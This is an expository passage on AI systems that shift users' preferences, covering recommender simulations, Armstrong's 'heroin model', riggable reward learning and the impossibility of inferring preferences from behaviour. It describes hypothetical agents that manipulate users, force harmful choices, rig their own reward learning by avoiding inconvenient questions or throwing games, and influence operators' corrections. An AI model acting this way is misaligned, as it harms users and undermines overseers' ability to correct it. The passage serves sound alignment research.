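Suppose staying late makes a user interested in the topic. A user clicks the next day if she stayed late or is interested, and otherwise clicks half the time. After the default, 67% of users click in either model. The path-specific score is the percentage who would click if each user stayed late or not as she would after the recommendation, but had the interest she would have after the default. In model 1, every user then has a reason to click, so the score is 100%. In model 2, user C has neither reason and clicks half the time, so the score is 83%. The recommendation's path-specific effect is therefore 33 percentage points in model 1 and 17 in model 2, and no experiment can show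 which model is right.

Stronger assumptions can get around this. Avin and colleagues note that such effects can be identifiable in linear models, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that a designer can build the necessary assumptions into a simulation. A simulator can run the same user through both evenings with the same random draws. But the designer then chooses whether the simulated users resemble model 1 or model 2, and no experiment on real people can show whether that choice is correct.

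### Three substitutes in a simulated news service

In practice, the designer has to use one of the three ways of estimating default preferences introduced earlier. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of each in a simulation.

| Method | What the designer must know | Version in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline: preferences under a trusted default policy | How preferences and the rest of the world would develop under that policy | Recommendations at random |
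| State baseline: a rule for how preferences usually drift | How preferences tend to change from one step to the next | Each user's favourite topic gains slightly at every step |
| Fixed state: preferences as recorded | The recorded preferences, and that they would change little | Interests at the start of the run |

The simulation, from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), models a news service with several types of user and article. By design, seeing an article always makes users more interested in its topic. Users also become more loyal to the service when its recommendations suit them, and loyal users visit more often.

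Krueger and colleagues wanted to show that a change in training can expose an incentive that a system had ignored. They trained 20 recommenders side by side, each a small neural network that learns to predict the next click. A recommender's own training doesn't reward it for making people more predictable later. Every ten steps, however, they replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate, which can favour recommenders whose earlier choices made users easier to predict. This selection improved accuracy, but users' interests also changed faster and further than without it.

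Farquhar and colleagues changed only the score that decides which recommenders survive. They scored each one on how accurate it would have been if users had held the default interests. Across 100 runs, all three methods slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, though the policy baseline did slightly better. Accuracy stayed about the same, and training took less than 15% longer.

Krueger and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, which moves each recommender to a new copy of the environment at every step so that it can't benefit from changes it caused earlier. This worked in their simplest tests but not in the news simulation. Farquhar and colleagues found that it reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but increased drift later because the recommenders ended up more accurate. In this simulation, accurate recommenders cause drift because they keep showing people the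 same topics, though even completely random recommendations cause some drift.

### What a wrong estimate costs

The three methods use different estimates of the default preferences, so at least two of the estimates must be wrong, yet the methods worked about equally well. This fits the paper's claim that even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive, as long as it doesn't depend on the agent's action. But the simulation is a weak test of this claim, because the simulated interests change slowly and the three estimates may never have differed much.

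Bob's case is a harsher test because the penalty failed there when the model badly underestimated his chance of converting. A path-specific objective with doing nothing as the default doesn't use that forecast. It scores ten conspiracy videos at −1,000, so the system doesn't show them to Bob, even though its model is just as wrong about their effect on him.

Errors about the default preferences matter more. A comment under Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual Control Incentives* (2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a service that suggests five posts in a row, each linked from the one before. Users follow a link to a cat post 50% of the time and a link to a panda post 40% of the time, but after reading one panda post they follow every later panda link. On average, five panda posts get 2 clicks and five cat posts get 0.97. A path-specific agent chooses cats because the panda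 posts would get only 0.66 clicks if users kept their original opinion of pandas.

If the designer wrongly estimates that users would originally follow 60% of panda links, the panda posts score 1.38. The agent then chooses them, and 40% of users become enthusiastic about pandas. The agent has no incentive to influence anyone, since it would choose the same posts even if opinions could never change. But users' opinions change anyway because of the designer's error.

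It is also hard to keep the estimate independent of the agent's action. Suppose the service shows everyone panda posts and then uses the overall click rate on panda links as its estimate of users' original interest. It will get 77%, because most of the clicks come from people who have already read a panda post. If training continues through several updates of this estimate, the agent can raise its later scores by converting people now, so it again has an incentive to do so.

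Carey and colleagues suggest avoiding this by learning from data in which each user saw only one post, or by assuming that posts don't affect each other. The commenter under Armstrong and Gorman's post objects that the assumption is false and that using only one post per user would severely limit the training data.

Even a perfect estimate doesn't protect people whose preferences are unstable. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user who would be radicalized by the content she currently finds most interesting. A path-specific agent would show her that content because it interests her now, and the agent's objective would not account for how the content changes her.

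A penalty on preference change would discourage this if the model predicted the change, but it would also discourage welcome changes, as in Diana's case. Krueger and colleagues often prefer to remove the incentive instead, because an agent with an incentive to preserve preferences might prevent people from changing their minds in response to good arguments.

### When part of a person counts as robust state

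Training removes the agent's incentive to change whatever the designer has classed as delicate, even if the estimate of the default preferences is wrong. But if the designer wrongly classes part of a person as robust, the agent keeps its full incentive to change that part.

The two papers that use the news simulation disagree about whether changes in reader loyalty are a problem. Krueger and colleagues treat changes in the audience as a possible harm. A publisher of inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and drive away moderates, which can look like better performance because the remaining readers are easier to predict. In their runs, the audience usually shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Farquhar and colleagues class loyalty as robust because they see nothing wrong with earning it through good service. As they intended, their objective had no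 appreciable effect on how fast loyalty changed, so it would do little to prevent the loss of moderate readers.

Sometimes the designer protects the right variable but overlooks another that changes with it. Armstrong and Gorman describe a mobile game in which an agent matches each new player with a stronger opponent, who carries either a longsword or an equally good but expensive mace. A player who loses to the mace comes to overrate it and buys one. To remove the agent's incentive to mislead players, the designer has it predict purchases as if players still ranked the weapons as they did at the start.

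But a player who loses to the mace also learns how to use one. The players who overrate the mace are the same ones who have learned to use it, so the agent's data can't show which of the two makes them buy it. If the agent's model attributes the purchases to skill, resetting the rankings changes nothing, and the agent keeps matching new players with mace carriers. To learn which explanation is right, the agent would need to observe players who had learned to use the mace but still ranked it as before, and such players are rare or don't exist. Any who do exist may be unusual, such as an artist who buys the mace because it looks good, and the agent would then base its treatment of everyone on the artist's behaviour.

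The incentive criterion's developers replied that it identifies what an agent has reason to control, and that the agent may still influence other things as a side effect. They renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong and Gorman consider the problem worse than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the rankings.

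Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear how to divide a real setting into variables, and that deciding which ones are delicate is an ethical choice. The commenter on the game example proposes protecting players' knowledge in the same way as their rankings, and then any other variable that turns out to influence purchases. Each addition makes the agent less able to increase sales by any means, and the commenter notes that a designer who wants to protect all of these variables could choose opponents at random instead.

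## Current preferences as the target: an assistant that forces heroin on its user

Path-specific training needs an estimate of the preferences a person would have had after a default action. A current-preference objective appears not to need this estimate, because it leaves later preferences out of the score. Carroll and colleagues describe the intuition that a system should have no incentive to change a person's preferences if its objective ignores every such change.

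In practice, the objective still depends on a model of change. Designers infer preferences from behaviour, and some of that behaviour happens after the system has affected the person. A system that plans ahead also has to forecast what the person will want, as in the earlier diet example.

### Learning what a user wants from how he reacts

Armstrong's blog post *Heroin model* (2016) shows how the inference can go wrong. An assistant can either force heroin on its user or leave him alone. The user then responds in one of five ways, from strongly seeking out heroin to strongly avoiding it. The assistant doesn't know the user's preferences. It treats them as a historical fact that it cannot change, and his behaviour as evidence about them. The design follows cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a proposal in which an AI system starts out uncertain about a person's reward function and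 learns it from what the person does.

The assistant considers five simple preferences, one for each possible reaction. It also considers 20 compound preferences, under which the user has one attitude to heroin if the assistant forces it on him and another if it doesn't. The table gives the values for four of the 25.

| What the user might prefer | Assistant forces heroin | Assistant leaves him alone |
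|---|---|---|
| Strongly dislikes heroin | −2 | 2 |
| Mildly dislikes heroin | −1 | 1 |
| Strongly likes heroin | 2 | −2 |
| Strongly likes it after forced heroin, mildly dislikes it otherwise | 2 | 1 |

At first, the assistant gives a probability of 45% to the user mildly disliking heroin and 45% to him strongly disliking it. Some compound preferences also amount to dislike, so it is over 90% sure that heroin is bad. Even if the remaining 10% all went to a strong liking, leaving the user alone would have an expected value of 1.15, against −1.15 for forcing heroin on him, so the assistant leaves him alone.

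The assistant then learns exactly how the user would react. He would desperately seek more heroin if it were forced on him, and would otherwise make a moderate effort to avoid it. Because the assistant assumes that people always act on their preferences, it infers that he has the compound preference in the table, the only one that fits both reactions. Under that preference, forcing heroin on him is worth 2 and leaving him alone is worth 1, so the assistant forces it on him.

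The result depends on treating a stronger reaction as a sign of a more valuable outcome. If the sober user avoided heroin strongly and the addicted user sought it only mildly, forcing it on him would score 1 and leaving him alone would score 2, so the same assistant would do no harm.

### Why better prediction makes it worse

The error is in the assistant's choice model, the map from preferences to behaviour. Under this model, a user who desperately seeks heroin after the assistant forces it on him must always have wanted it under those conditions. In reality, the drug overwrites his preferences and makes him seek more heroin, whatever he wanted before. An accurate model would predict the same desperate seeking for all 25 preferences, so the assistant could not infer from it which one he has.

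With the accurate map, the only informative fact is that the sober user moderately avoids heroin. The simple mild dislike and four compound preferences fit that fact. The mild dislike had a prior probability of 45% and the four compound preferences had at most 10% combined, so the mild dislike now has a probability of at least 82%. Forcing heroin on the user is then worth at most −0.45 on average, while leaving him alone is worth 1.

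Both maps correctly predict the same reactions, so no observation gives the assistant a reason to switch. Any behaviour fits the assumption that people act on their preferences if those preferences can be complicated enough. A later theorem states this problem in general form. Armstrong concludes that the assistant cannot learn the right map by observation, and that it behaves worse as it gets better at predicting the user.

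Allowing for human error in the map doesn't help much. Suppose the map gives a 1% chance to each reaction that doesn't match a person's preferences, and the compound preference starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000. After three observations of the user in each condition, the compound preference is nevertheless by far the most probable, because an addict reacts the same way every time, and the same error is unlikely to occur that consistently.

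The designer also can't rule out compound preferences, because people have them. A reply in the post's discussion uses a sock as the example instead of heroin. Someone who receives one sock may look for a second, even if he wouldn't otherwise have looked for socks, and nobody would say that the first sock had overwritten his values. To distinguish the sock from the heroin, the assistant has to know which experiences change preferences and which only give existing preferences something new to act on. This knowledge is a model of how preferences change, which the current-preference objective was supposed to make unnecessary.

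### What the user's behaviour cannot settle

A commenter on *Heroin model* objects that the assistant's conclusion doesn't follow from its data even if the user is perfectly rational. Because the user never decides whether the assistant forces heroin on him, subtracting 1,000 from the value of everything that happens after forced heroin wouldn't change any prediction about his behaviour. Forcing heroin would then be worth −998, and the assistant would leave him alone. The data fit both the original values and the altered ones, so what the assistant does depends on which its prior favours.

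Adding a constant to the reward function is usually harmless under a current-preference objective, but this constant applies to only one branch of the function, and the assistant chooses which branch is used.

Another comment imagines a drug whose only effect is to cure its own withdrawal symptoms. Nobody gains by starting it, but anyone who has started has good reason to continue. An addict's desperate search for this drug shows that he is much better off taking it than going without it, but not that he is better off than if he had never started.

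Armstrong replies that the model was originally about reward signals, with the assistant estimating the size of a reward from the user's later behaviour. Seeking heroin strongly therefore counted as evidence that it had high value. The commenter asks why this behaviour isn't equally good evidence that going without heroin is terrible, and Armstrong agrees that this is a good point.

The commenter suggests comparing the two branches by watching whether the user tries to bring the event about or prevent it. If he does neither, the assistant should value both branches equally and would have no incentive to choose either. This would probably work for forced injections, which most people resist. It would work less well for a feed that gradually shifts the user's tastes, because he won't resist a change he hasn't noticed, and the assistant would interpret his lack of resistance as indifference.

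They also disagree about whether the assistant makes the user's preferences easier to satisfy. The commenter points out that an addict might want twice as much heroin as the assistant can supply, and that a system designed to create easily satisfied preferences would do better to make people want the speed of light to exceed 100 metres per second, which it always does. Armstrong answers that heroin is only a first step. Once the user is addicted, the assistant could offer him heroin for agreeing that some proposed reward function is his true one. If it assumes that he answers rationally, it can then conclude that he has whatever reward function it proposes. The commenter expects a precise version of this argument to fail for the same reason as before, since behaviour can't distinguish a reward function from the same function minus 1,000.

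The objection is a good reason to doubt that such an assistant would force heroin on people. But it doesn't make the objective safer, because the assistant's decision now depends on a number that can't be inferred from the user's behaviour.

### The poet who gets what he wanted

Even a system that knows exactly what a person wants today can go wrong. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he finds he dislikes it.

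A current-preference objective scores every step by Derek's initial ambition, so the best policy is to get him writing and keep him at it. Derek later values each step of life as a poet at −10, but the total of −90 over nine such steps doesn't enter the score. Carroll and colleagues add that it is easy to construct examples in which the later unhappiness is arbitrarily large.

Derek's assistant gains nothing from the change in his preferences, unlike the system that profited from converting Bob. The change is a side effect of giving Derek what he wanted. An assistant with a counterfactual objective that uses inaction as the baseline would follow the same policy, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

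If the assistant instead replans at every step using Derek's latest preferences, it encourages him while he is ambitious and leaves him alone once he is unhappy. This spares him endless encouragement to continue a life he dislikes, but the assistant still leads him into that life and will encourage him again if his ambition returns.

It is debatable whether the original policy fails Derek. Some people would accept an unhappy life for the sake of work they care about, and Derek's ambition never depended on his being happy. But the objective leaves out his unhappiness, so a designer can't use it to weigh that unhappiness against his ambition. To learn of this conflict before deploying the assistant, the designer must forecast how Derek will feel about being a poet.

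The assistant needs a forecast too, because Derek will probably try to stop if he comes to dislike being a poet. If it assumes his enthusiasm will last, it will overestimate how much he writes. If it predicts the change correctly, it can plan to keep pressuring him to write or, where possible, to prevent the change.

Carroll and colleagues describe a plan to prevent preference change in a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which a human player and an AI partner make soup together. The player enjoys some tasks more than others, and doing a task makes him like it more. Suppose he starts out caring only about the score and delivering finished soups. If he puts a single onion in a pot, his preferences move halfway towards handling onions, and he becomes more willing to do that instead of delivering soups.

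The player initially places no value on handling onions. A partner trained on his initial preferences therefore has an incentive to block him from putting an onion in a pot, even when adding it would raise the score. The partner gives no weight to his later preferences, but it has to predict them to choose its actions, and it uses the prediction to stop his preferences from changing.

### Learning and acting at the same time

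A deployed assistant often learns about its user while acting, so its actions can affect the evidence it learns from. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions that such learning should meet. The paper describes the assumed link between evidence and preferences as a learning process, a rule that gives each possible reward function a probability based on everything the agent has done and observed. The agent also has a prior, which gives a probability to each way the world might be.

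A learning process is uninfluenceable if it amounts to finding out a fact about the world. Formally, there has to be some way of assigning reward functions to possible worlds, P(R | w), such that for every history

P(R | history) = Σ_w P(R | w) · P(w | history)

The agent's actions can affect how much it learns about which world it is in, but not which reward function belongs to that world.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent can't push the result in any direction on average. This means the expected reward function, averaged over all the histories a policy might produce, is the same for every policy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't always true.

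In the paper's running example, a child chooses between banking and medicine by asking one parent and adopting the answer as a goal. Banking earns a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. The rule for turning an answer into a goal is always the same, but whether the rule meets the two conditions depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
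|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Yes | No |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | No | No |

If the parents agree, the child learns the same fact from either one. But a child who knows that they disagree chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues show that such a child may even accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother. The child still asks her, becomes a banker and earns 9, instead of asking the father and earning 1. Yet asking the father and becoming a banker anyway would have scored 1 point more by both the banker's and the doctor's reward functions.

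If the parents answer independently, the child has an even chance of either career whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. But suppose the mother would say banker and the father doctor. The child would then become certain of banking after asking the mother and of medicine after asking the father. No fact about that world determines which career is right, so the process is influenceable.

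An agent can exploit a process that is unriggable but influenceable. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can change this so that it earns the reward if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the change because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

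Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid where each move reduced the reward by 0.1 and an agent could collect either a banker's money or a doctor's stethoscope. If the agent didn't ask a parent, the learning rule gave each career a probability of one half. When both parents were certain to say doctor, the agent learned to collect the money without asking them. It scored 4.9 under the even split between careers but −0.1 under the goal that either parent would have given it. An assistant trained this way could have a reason not to ask its user a question when it expects an inconvenient answer.

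One remedy is to base the goal on evidence that the agent can't affect. The paper illustrates this with a reward function written down and placed in an envelope. If the agent's goal is whatever will be in the envelope in an hour, the agent can write its own reward function. If the goal is whatever was there an hour ago, which resembles a current-preference objective, the agent's learning is uninfluenceable. Its learning is also uninfluenceable if the goal is what would have been there in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, which resembles a counterfactual objective.

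Armstrong and colleagues tested the counterfactual version on the grid. They defined the correct goal as whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", this agent fetched the stethoscope immediately and scored 0.9.

### A condition that the heroin assistant meets

The heroin assistant's learning is uninfluenceable. The assistant treats the user's preferences as fixed, and its map assigns one preference to each pair of reactions he might have. The map is inaccurate because it implies that the assistant's actions only reveal or satisfy what he already wants, when forcing heroin on him actually changes what he wants.

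The definition doesn't rule out this error because it takes the link between evidence and preferences as given. Even a rule under which the assistant always concluded that the user wants heroin, whatever he did, would be uninfluenceable. A developer who proved that an assistant's learning was uninfluenceable would still have to show that its choice model stays accurate for people the assistant has already affected.

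A theorem in Armstrong and colleagues' 2020 paper clarifies the dependence on assumptions. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same best behaviour. The counterpart can assign unusual reward functions to those worlds.

In the counterpart of the example where the child's parents answer independently, the right goal depends on what both parents would say. If both would say banker, it is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. If they would disagree, it is half the banker's reward plus half the doctor's. After the mother says banker, the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the average of the two goals is the banker's reward. The child acts as before, but its learning now counts as discovering a fact about the world. Similarly, once the model allows sufficiently unusual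 preferences, the assistant's effect on its user counts as a discovery about him.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers who want to meet either condition therefore have to settle many details in advance, including, in the child's case, what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". For the heroin assistant, they would have to fix the map before deployment. If operators later noticed that the assistant was mistaking addiction for a preference, they could correct it only if the design allowed changes at run time, and the assistant could then gain by influencing which corrections they made. The paper leaves open whether a learning process could be "almost unriggable" and still be easy to correct.

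## Why behaviour cannot separate what people want from how rationally they act

The heroin assistant could predict its user perfectly and still misjudge what he wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem affects every attempt to infer preferences from behaviour alone. People make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to work out both what they want and how well they pursue it, but sees only the behaviour that results from the two together.

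The paper calls the link between preferences and behaviour a planner. A planner is a choice model that takes a reward function and returns behaviour, meaning the action a person would take in every possible situation, including any mistakes. A planner and a reward function explain a person if the planner turns that reward function into the person's actual behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows this behaviour perfectly, so more observation can't help.

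### Any preferences fit any behaviour

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return that behaviour.

Suppose Bob watches a cookery video in the afternoon and a conspiracy video late at night. The table gives five explanations. Each pair of numbers gives the value of the cookery video, then that of the conspiracy video.

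| Explanation | Afternoon values | Night values | How Bob chooses | What a system maximizing these values would show him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | The better video in the afternoon; the conspiracy video at night, whatever its value | Cookery both times |
| Indifference | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | As he does now, whatever the values | Anything |
| Perfect choice | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Always the better video | What he already watches |
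| Perverse choice | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Always the worse video | The opposite of what he watches |
| Tiredness, negated | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | The worse video in the afternoon; the conspiracy video at night, whatever its value | Conspiracy both times |

All five predict exactly the same viewing. Armstrong and Mindermann call indifference, perfect choice and perverse choice "degenerate pairs". Anyone can construct them from a list of Bob's actions alone.

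Other ambiguities in inferring rewards are easier to handle. For example, watching a rational person in enough different environments narrows down the rewards they could have. This doesn't work for Bob, because each of the five explanations has a version that also fits his actions in the added environments.

The potential cost of choosing the wrong explanation is high. The regret of a policy is the gap between the best total reward available and the total that the policy achieves. Using an earlier result about corrupted reward signals, the paper shows that for any policy π a system might follow,

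max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

The person's behaviour can't rule out a reward function under which the policy has at least half of the maximum possible regret.

To see why, take the reward function with the largest gap between its best and worst policies. Any policy's regret is the distance from its score to the top of that gap, and its regret under the negated reward function is the distance to the bottom. The two distances add up to the whole gap, so at least one is half or more. If a system picks one video for Bob and values run from −1 to 1, the worst possible regret is 2. A coin toss limits the expected regret to 1, and no policy can guarantee less, even if the system knows everything Bob would ever do.

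### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Any explanation of Bob's behaviour must generate that behaviour, so adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns a program for the explanation into a program for the behaviour. Another short addition turns a program for the behaviour into a degenerate pair. In the indifferent pair, for example, the planner runs that program and the reward function is zero everywhere. The programs for degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any explanation, provided the programming language can express these steps briefly.

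Negating both the planner and the reward function also adds almost no complexity, since it takes only two minus signs. Which version needs the minus signs depends on the language, because "choose the highest value" and "choose the lowest value" are about equally short instructions. An observer who considered only the two tiredness explanations and gave them equal probability would assign every video an expected value of zero.

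The paper also argues that a reasonable explanation, one that matches human judgements about rationality, is longer than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation has to specify what counts as a bias and how large each bias is. People disagree across cultures about what counts as a bias, and sometimes change their minds.

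This part of the argument is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. If someone's behaviour comes from wanting things and making mistakes, an explanation in those terms can be complicated and still be part of the shortest program for that behaviour. The point about negation doesn't depend on the conjecture, because it applies even if the reasonable explanation is the shortest.

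Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the behaviour it copies. Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair has one part that is as short as possible.

### A network that predicted better and inferred worse

Degenerate explanations occur in practice, even though methods for inferring rewards work well on many well-defined problems. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) encountered them in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They trained a neural network to act as the planner for simulated demonstrators moving around a 14 × 14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were optimal. Others planned only a few steps ahead, overvalued immediate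 rewards, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each kind also had a noisy version.

The researchers scored each inferred reward function by the true reward a system would earn by maximizing it, as a percentage of the most it could earn. A network that learned the planner and the rewards together from scratch predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's moves after the walls had changed, while a network that started out imitating an optimal planner predicted 64%. But the rewards inferred by the first network scored 3%, against 89% for the second. The first network scored 3% for all twelve kinds of demonstrator, which suggests that it had learned to predict moves without using the rewards, much as the indifferent planner does.

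Starting from an optimal planner means assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want. This approach earned 86% on average across the twelve demonstrators. Another approach gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations and earned 90%. Networks trained to assume perfect choice earned 67%, and those trained to assume noisily rational choice earned 80%.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the inaccuracy of a neural-network planner outweighs the benefit of learning biases. They base this on a comparison with an exact model of an optimal demonstrator, which earned 98% when the demonstrator was optimal. But the exact model earned only 9% when the same demonstrator was noisy, and it averaged 72% over all twelve cases, less than either learning method.

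*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also uses tasks with known rewards, but learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour without modelling the planner. These approaches are useful when someone can say what people wanted in the training tasks. They are harder to apply to an AI system that influences its users, because the planner may change too. Shah and colleagues assume that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. If a feed changes how Bob makes decisions, a planner learned from his earlier behaviour will lead to wrong interpretations of his later behaviour.

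### Manipulation as regret by a person's own reward function

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use planners and reward functions to define manipulation, which they call overriding. A system overrides a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret, as measured by that function. For example, a manipulative advert might lead someone to buy a product that serves them badly. A system that naively learned from the purchase would infer that they liked the product.

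The definition can classify an act as manipulation even if the person's preferences never changed. But applying it requires knowing the person's reward function, and behaviour can't supply that. Suppose Bob avoids conspiracy content if the system leaves him alone and seeks it out after exposure. The appendix considers three explanations for this kind of pattern:

- Bob is rational throughout and has a compound preference, which is against the content before exposure and in favour of it afterwards.
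- Exposure destroyed his rationality but happens to make him do exactly what that compound preference favours.
- He still wants what he always wanted, and exposure makes him act against it.

Only the third implies that exposing Bob leads to high regret. The degenerate pairs have even stranger implications. If Bob is indifferent or always chooses perfectly, his behaviour never causes regret and no system can manipulate him. If he always chooses against his own preferences, everything he does causes regret.

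Armstrong and Mindermann consider the compound preference very unlikely, but point out that even a small chance that it is correct may make overriding worthwhile. The system can instil a new preference that is easy to satisfy and barely conflicts with the old one. Suppose Bob's outcome scores 50 by his original preferences whether or not the system overrides them, and would score 100 by the new ones if it does. If there is a 1% probability that the compound preference is his true one, overriding has an expected score of 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 100 = 50.5, compared with 50 for leaving him alone.

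Under this definition, a system also overrides a person if it could make them more rational and doesn't, so doing nothing is not a neutral default. For example, the personal trainer could nudge Diana off the couch. If her energized reward function is the true one, the trainer overrides her by leaving her there for ten steps, which scores −1,000 by that function, whereas nudging her scores 1,000.

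The definition can therefore give different results for Bob and Diana even though their payoffs are identical, but only because the designer has decided that Bob's true preferences are his earlier ones and Diana's are her later ones. The paper also acknowledges that the definition doesn't capture ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination.

### Three readings of one change in behaviour

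Armstrong and Mindermann work with a fixed reward function. Their theorem extends easily to preferences that change, although they don't take this step. If a sequence of reward functions, one for each moment, replaces the single one, a planner that ignores the sequence can still produce the observed behaviour, so any history of preferences fits any history of behaviour. Without a choice model, even a perfect experiment that showed exactly how people behave under a policy and under the baseline could not identify the preference shift the policy induced.

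Armstrong's post *Humans have no values* describes a similar puzzle. A simple machine presses one button until an outsider presses a button marked X, then switches to a different button. The post gives three plausible reward functions for the machine. A change in a person's behaviour can also be interpreted in at least three ways.

Suppose Bob avoids conspiracy content at first, then sees a lot of it in his feed and starts seeking it out. His preferences may have changed. He may have a fixed preference that depends on his history, like the person in the earlier example who looks for a second sock only after receiving the first. Or he may have a fixed preference against the content and a new compulsion that makes him act against that preference. The table uses Bob's earlier payoffs over ten steps, with inaction as the baseline and a penalty weight of 100.

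| Reading | Steps with an induced preference shift | Penalty for preference change | Regret of showing the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed preference | 9 | 900 | 1,100 by his old preferences, 0 by his new ones |
| Fixed preference that depends on history | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lapse in rationality | 0 | 0 | 1,100 |

The original Bob gets 100 from being left alone and −1,000 from ten steps of conspiracy content, which gives the regret of 1,100. If his preference depends on history, showing the content is worth 800 and is the best available plan. Leaving him alone then has a regret of 700, so the appendix's definition would count that as the manipulation.

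A penalty for preference change deters the system under the first reading, as in the original calculation. Under the history-dependent reading, the penalty is zero and the content still earns 800. If Bob's behaviour is read as a lapse, the result depends on where the reward comes from. If the designer scores the content by Bob's fixed preferences, it is worth −1,000 and the system avoids it without a penalty. If the reward comes from Bob's logged reactions, the content still earns 800 and the penalty is again zero.

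A designer could deal with the lapse by adding a second penalty for regret. Neither penalty would do anything if the model treated Bob's conversion as a fixed preference that depends on history. As the sock example showed, a designer can't simply exclude that reading. A company also has a reason to favour it, because it allows the company to keep whatever engagement the feed produces.

### Assumptions that have to come from people

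Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and these judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and they can't have learned these from watching behaviour. The paper calls these normative assumptions. A common one is that people choose optimally apart from random errors.

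Armstrong's post *Normative assumptions* illustrates how much such judgements depend on context. In the standard anchoring experiment, people offer more for a product after hearing a high random number. Armstrong imagines two variations, one where the seller compliments or insults the buyer, and another where this is also broadcast to the world. Even if the offers changed by the same amount, he would call the effect of the random number a bias and the effect of public treatment perfectly rational, with private treatment in between. The designer of a video feed has to make the same kind of judgement about whether the order in which videos appear is a good reason to want one of them.

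Asking people directly, for instance by treating regret as evidence of a mistake, can mislead. The post notes that people lie and have biases about their own values, and that any labels used to filter out such answers also come from people. Regret is harder still to interpret when preferences change, because a converted Bob may sincerely regret the years he avoided conspiracy videos.

Recent methods make narrower assumptions. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lowers the consistency parameter β when training on people's ratings of AI output wherever cognitive biases are likely to distort a rating, so that such ratings count as weaker evidence of what the rater wants. This method still needs a way to tell where biases are likely. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates language models' preferences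 together with several sources of error, including short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat earlier choices, and random lapses. It can account only for the kinds of error it includes.

A known bias can even make it easier to infer what someone wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so his choice doesn't show which one he prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the one he values more, which reveals his preference.

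### Evidence beyond ordinary choices

A person's thought process might also distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Another appendix by Armstrong and Mindermann describes Alice, who has a very strong poker hand and calls instead of folding. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The reward functions for these two motives are exact negatives of each other in this situation. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could show which explanation is right, provided that a variable labelled as her chance of winning really represented that. A brain has no such labels, so a researcher would need another way to establish what its activity represents.

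A commenter on Armstrong's post *Is my result wrong* objects that the mathematics doesn't connect values to anything observable. The objection is fair, since the theorem shows only that behaviour doesn't determine preferences. It leaves open whether facts about the brain, combined with an agreed definition of a preference, could determine them.

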